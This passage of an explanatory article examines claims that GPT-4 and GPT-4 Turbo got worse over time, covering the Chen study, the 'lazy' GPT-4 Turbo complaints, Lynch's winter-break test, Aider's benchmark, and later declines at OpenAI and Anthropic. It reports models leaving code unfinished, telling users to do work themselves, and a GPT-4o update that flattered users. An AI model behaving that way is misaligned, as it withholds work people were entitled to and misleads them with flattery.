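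This shows that the study's results depended heavily on the set-up, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could still identify primes. All 100 numbers were prime, so the new message might only have made the models more likely to output "Yes". The programmer also used another model to extract the final answers, which could have helped GPT-3.5, since it tended to write "No" first and then reach the right conclusion. A proper test would have included composite numbers without small factors, and several prompts designed to make the June version write out its divisions. Outsiders can no longer run such a test, because OpenAI has shut down the snapshots.

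## OpenAI's response and the complaints about a "lazy" GPT-4

On 20 July 2023, two days after the study appeared, OpenAI added a statement to its June announcement of the new models. It said that most of its metrics for new versions had improved, but that "there may be some tasks where the performance gets worse", which was why it let developers keep using a fixed version of a model. OpenAI also promised to keep the March models available until at least 13 June 2024, nine months longer than planned.

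A week before OpenAI's statement, Peter Welinder had claimed that the company made each new version smarter than the one before. In the statement, OpenAI described this as a priority, without claiming to have achieved it, and admitted that its evaluation methods weren't perfect. It published no scores and did not list the tasks that had got worse. The only improvement it described was in function calling.

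OpenAI also said it was trying to improve refusal behaviour, along with instruction following and factual accuracy. So it may have regarded some of GPT-4's new refusals as progress, though it didn't say which.

Simon Willison told the journalist Benj Edwards that "the lack of release notes and transparency may be the biggest story here". Pinning a model version met part of his complaint, but it didn't help subscribers on the ChatGPT website, and developers still didn't know what would change when they eventually had to switch versions. OpenAI said it was working on giving developers more visibility.

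### GPT-4 Turbo and the complaints of late 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo on 6 November 2023, according to endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* table. It cost less than GPT-4, was trained on more recent data and could process much longer texts. Its first snapshot was gpt-4-1106-preview. By late January, more than 70% of requests from OpenAI's GPT-4 API customers went to GPT-4 Turbo.

Complaints about unfinished work soon followed. *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy* (Griffin, 2023) described people who asked for code and got a fragment, with instructions to fill in the rest themselves. Others said ChatGPT told them they could do the job themselves. Many suspected OpenAI had shortened the answers on purpose to save computing power.

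On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints from ChatGPT's X account. It said that it hadn't updated the model since 11 November, that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional", and that it was looking into a fix. One user asked in reply how a model's behaviour could change if nobody had changed the model.

OpenAI gave a partial explanation in further posts, which The Decoder collected in *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. It said that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that customers and staff might take a long time to notice the pattern. It also said that two training runs on the same data could produce models that differed noticeably in personality, writing style, refusal behavior and test scores. OpenAI said it tested each new model on fixed sets of questions and in A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare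 the results, before deciding whether the model was an improvement.

The complaints could be justified even if OpenAI's statement was true. OpenAI was comparing the model in December with the same model in mid-November, while many users were comparing it with the GPT-4 they had used before that. A fault present from the start would have become obvious only as more people moved to the new model and gave it longer tasks. OpenAI also did not say whether it had changed ChatGPT's system prompt or the other software around the model.

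The makers of Aider, an open-source tool that uses language models to edit code, also had trouble detecting the laziness. They had long tested models on 133 short Python exercises, but Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* reports that GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on only two or three of these, the ones with the most code. A company that relied on short exercises could easily have missed a fault that annoyed people working on large files every day.

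The cost-cutting theory also returned. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* pointed out that a lazier chatbot would save OpenAI money, and cited an estimate that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run. Saving money is a reasonable motive for shortening answers to subscribers, who paid a flat fee, but a weaker one in the API, where developers paid for each token and shorter answers earned OpenAI less. Lazy answers also appeared in Aider's use of the API.

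### The winter break hypothesis

Another explanation, suggested by some users, was that the model might have learned to do less work in December because it was trained on the writing of people, who tend to do less then. ChatGPT's system prompt gave the model the date. The developer Rob Lynch tested this on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. In a post that Willison (2023) reproduced on 11 December, Lynch described sending the same programming task under two system prompts, one giving the month as May and the other as December. The 477 responses for May averaged 4,298 characters, and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5% fewer.

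Lynch compared the averages with a t-test, a standard check on whether a difference could be due to chance. By this test, a gap this large would arise less than once in four million tries if the date had no effect. That made the effect look certain, but it was small. Lynch's figures imply that response lengths had a standard deviation of roughly 630 characters, three times the gap between the two dates. If the lengths followed a bell curve, a random May response would be longer than a random December one only about 59% of the time.

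Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist, objected to Lynch's statistics and could not reproduce the result. The t-test is most reliable when values follow a bell curve. Program lengths may not, but this matters less with samples as large as Lynch's. The failed replication isn't conclusive either, because with 100 responses per date, the same test would miss a real difference of this size about a third of the time. Lynch had also used only one task, so even a solid result would not have shown that the difference extended to other tasks.

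The bigger weakness is that Lynch measured length, while users were complaining about missing code. A program can be short but complete, or long but mostly comments. The average also doesn't show how the difference arose. It would fall by 5% if every December response were 5% shorter, which hardly anyone would notice, or if one in ten left out half the program, which would give those users good reason to complain. To tell these cases apart, someone would have had to run the programs or check them for gaps.

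At most, the test suggested that a date in the prompt could slightly change the length of an answer. It compared one model with itself, so it could not show that GPT-4 had declined.

### Aider's benchmark and the January fix

Aider's developer built a more direct test, with 89 tasks drawn from nine popular Python projects. In each task, the model had to move a function out of a class (a unit that groups related code) and make it standalone, without changing what it did. This is mostly cutting and pasting, but the functions were long enough that a "lazy" model might write a comment such as "include original method body" instead of the code. An automatic check confirmed that the new file was valid Python and that the moved function was about as large as the original. The developer described this as a basic sanity check, since a function of the right size could still contain mistakes.

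Aider normally had the model write a block of existing code and then its replacement. Its developer also tried unified diffs, a common format in which a plus or minus sign marks each line to add or remove.

| Share of tasks passed | GPT-4, June 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-replace blocks | 26% | 20% |
| Unified diffs | 59% | 61% |

These scores modestly support the complaints. With the usual format, the June model beat its November successor even though it couldn't read 28% of the files because they were too long. But the November model failed about 71 tasks, and Aider found lazy comments in only 12 of its answers, so most of the failures must have had another cause, such as an edit that the tool couldn't apply. The "laziness" score therefore measured format as well as substance, as did the study's original code score. The number of lazy comments is closer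 to what users were complaining about, but Aider did not give that number for the June model.

Switching to unified diffs reduced the lazy answers from 12 to 4 and tripled the overall score, so the November model could do much more of this work than it usually did. Aider's developer guessed that the format made the model write as if for a program, which needs every line, rather than a person, who can fill in gaps. The developer also tried a prompt claiming that the user was blind, had no hands, would tip $2,000 and was traumatised by truncated code. It lowered the scores with both formats, although Semafor had reported that ChatGPT worked better if users said they had no hands.

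Other coding tests gave mixed results for GPT-4 Turbo. The Decoder mentioned one in which it solved fewer problems than the older model and often needed a second attempt. On Aider's short exercises, it did significantly better at the first attempt than the March and June models. It also scored slightly higher on broader tests. Epoch AI's *GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)* gives a preview version a score of 125 on an index that combines many benchmarks, against 122 for the GPT-4 of March 2023. On a set of difficult science questions, the newer model scored 42% and the older one 36%. These questions have short answers, so a model that leaves long programs unfinished can still do well on them.

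OpenAI released a replacement, gpt-4-0125-preview, on 25 January 2024. Its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) said the model completed tasks such as writing code more thoroughly and "is intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". The company gave no measurements and did not explain what had caused the problem. On 4 February, Sam Altman wrote on X that GPT-4 should now be much less lazy.

Aider's benchmark showed the opposite, as a user of the code editor Cursor reported in the forum thread *New Benchmark shows the new gpt-4-0125-preview is lazier than the previous version*. According to Best of AI's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding*, a summary of Aider's findings, the next version of GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, passed 34% of the refactoring tasks and was the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model so far. Aider kept the November model, the one that had prompted the complaints,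 as its default.

This casts doubt on whether OpenAI's fix worked for large editing jobs. It doesn't rule out an improvement on everyday requests, because Aider's developer chose the tasks to provoke laziness. The April result is also evidence against the winter break hypothesis, under which a model should have been less lazy by spring.

### Declines with a published cause

OpenAI never explained GPT-4's laziness in 2023, but AI companies have since found the causes of several other declines. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update whose training had made the model excessively flattering. Two declines in 2026 had causes other than training.

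In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the decline to three separate changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long waits were making the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. Claude then seemed forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
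- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a wider set of tests then found a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems at first, and the company had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. The changes never affected the API, so a test of pinned snapshots, like the one Chen and colleagues ran, would have found nothing wrong. This makes the May 2023 complaints about the ChatGPT website more credible than OpenAI's assurances about its API might suggest, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had made similar mistakes.

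In the other case, an entry for 25 September 2026 in OpenAI's *Changelog* reports that a bug in how OpenAI encoded images had made GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna worse at understanding them. OpenAI had released both models three days earlier. The entry advises developers who use images to rerun their evaluations. It names the models, the kind of task and the cause, which is more information than GPT-4's users got in 2023, but it doesn't give the size of the decline.

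### What can still be checked

OpenAI kept the March version of GPT-4 available well beyond the date it had promised. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that gpt-4-0314 closed on 26 March 2026, together with the November and January previews of GPT-4 Turbo. Batista (2026), in *Fim de uma era*, reported four days later that the shutdown had gone ahead, and endoflife.date also gives 26 March as the end date for GPT-4. *Deprecations* schedules gpt-4-0613 to close on 23 October. Both of the study's GPT-3.5 snapshots had closed in September 2024, according to a developer's list in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice*.

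| Snapshot | Role in the dispute | Shut down |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 | GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 13 September 2024 |
| gpt-4-0314 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0613 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | The "lazy" GPT-4 Turbo | 26 March 2026 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | The intended fix | 26 March 2026 |

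Researchers had more than two and a half years to send new prompts to both versions of GPT-4 side by side. Now they can only study saved answers. Chen and colleagues published the responses they collected, so anyone can score them again. For example, a reader could sort the composite numbers by their smallest factor to see whether the March version recognised only the easy ones, or count how many of its answers contain actual divisions.

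Re-scoring can't show whether a better prompt would have made the June version write out its reasoning, because that would require new answers from the model. OpenAI says a shut-down model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity afterward. It does not say whether this applies to gpt-4-0613. OpenAI could still run the test itself if it has kept the model.

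Repeating the study on newer models is possible but in some ways harder. OpenAI now retires snapshots sooner. The first version of GPT-5, released in August 2025, is due to shut down after 16 months, on 11 December 2026. Chen and colleagues reduced randomness by setting the temperature to 0.1, but OpenAI does not let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra. Anyone comparing versions of that model would need to run each prompt several times to distinguish changes in its behavior from random variation.
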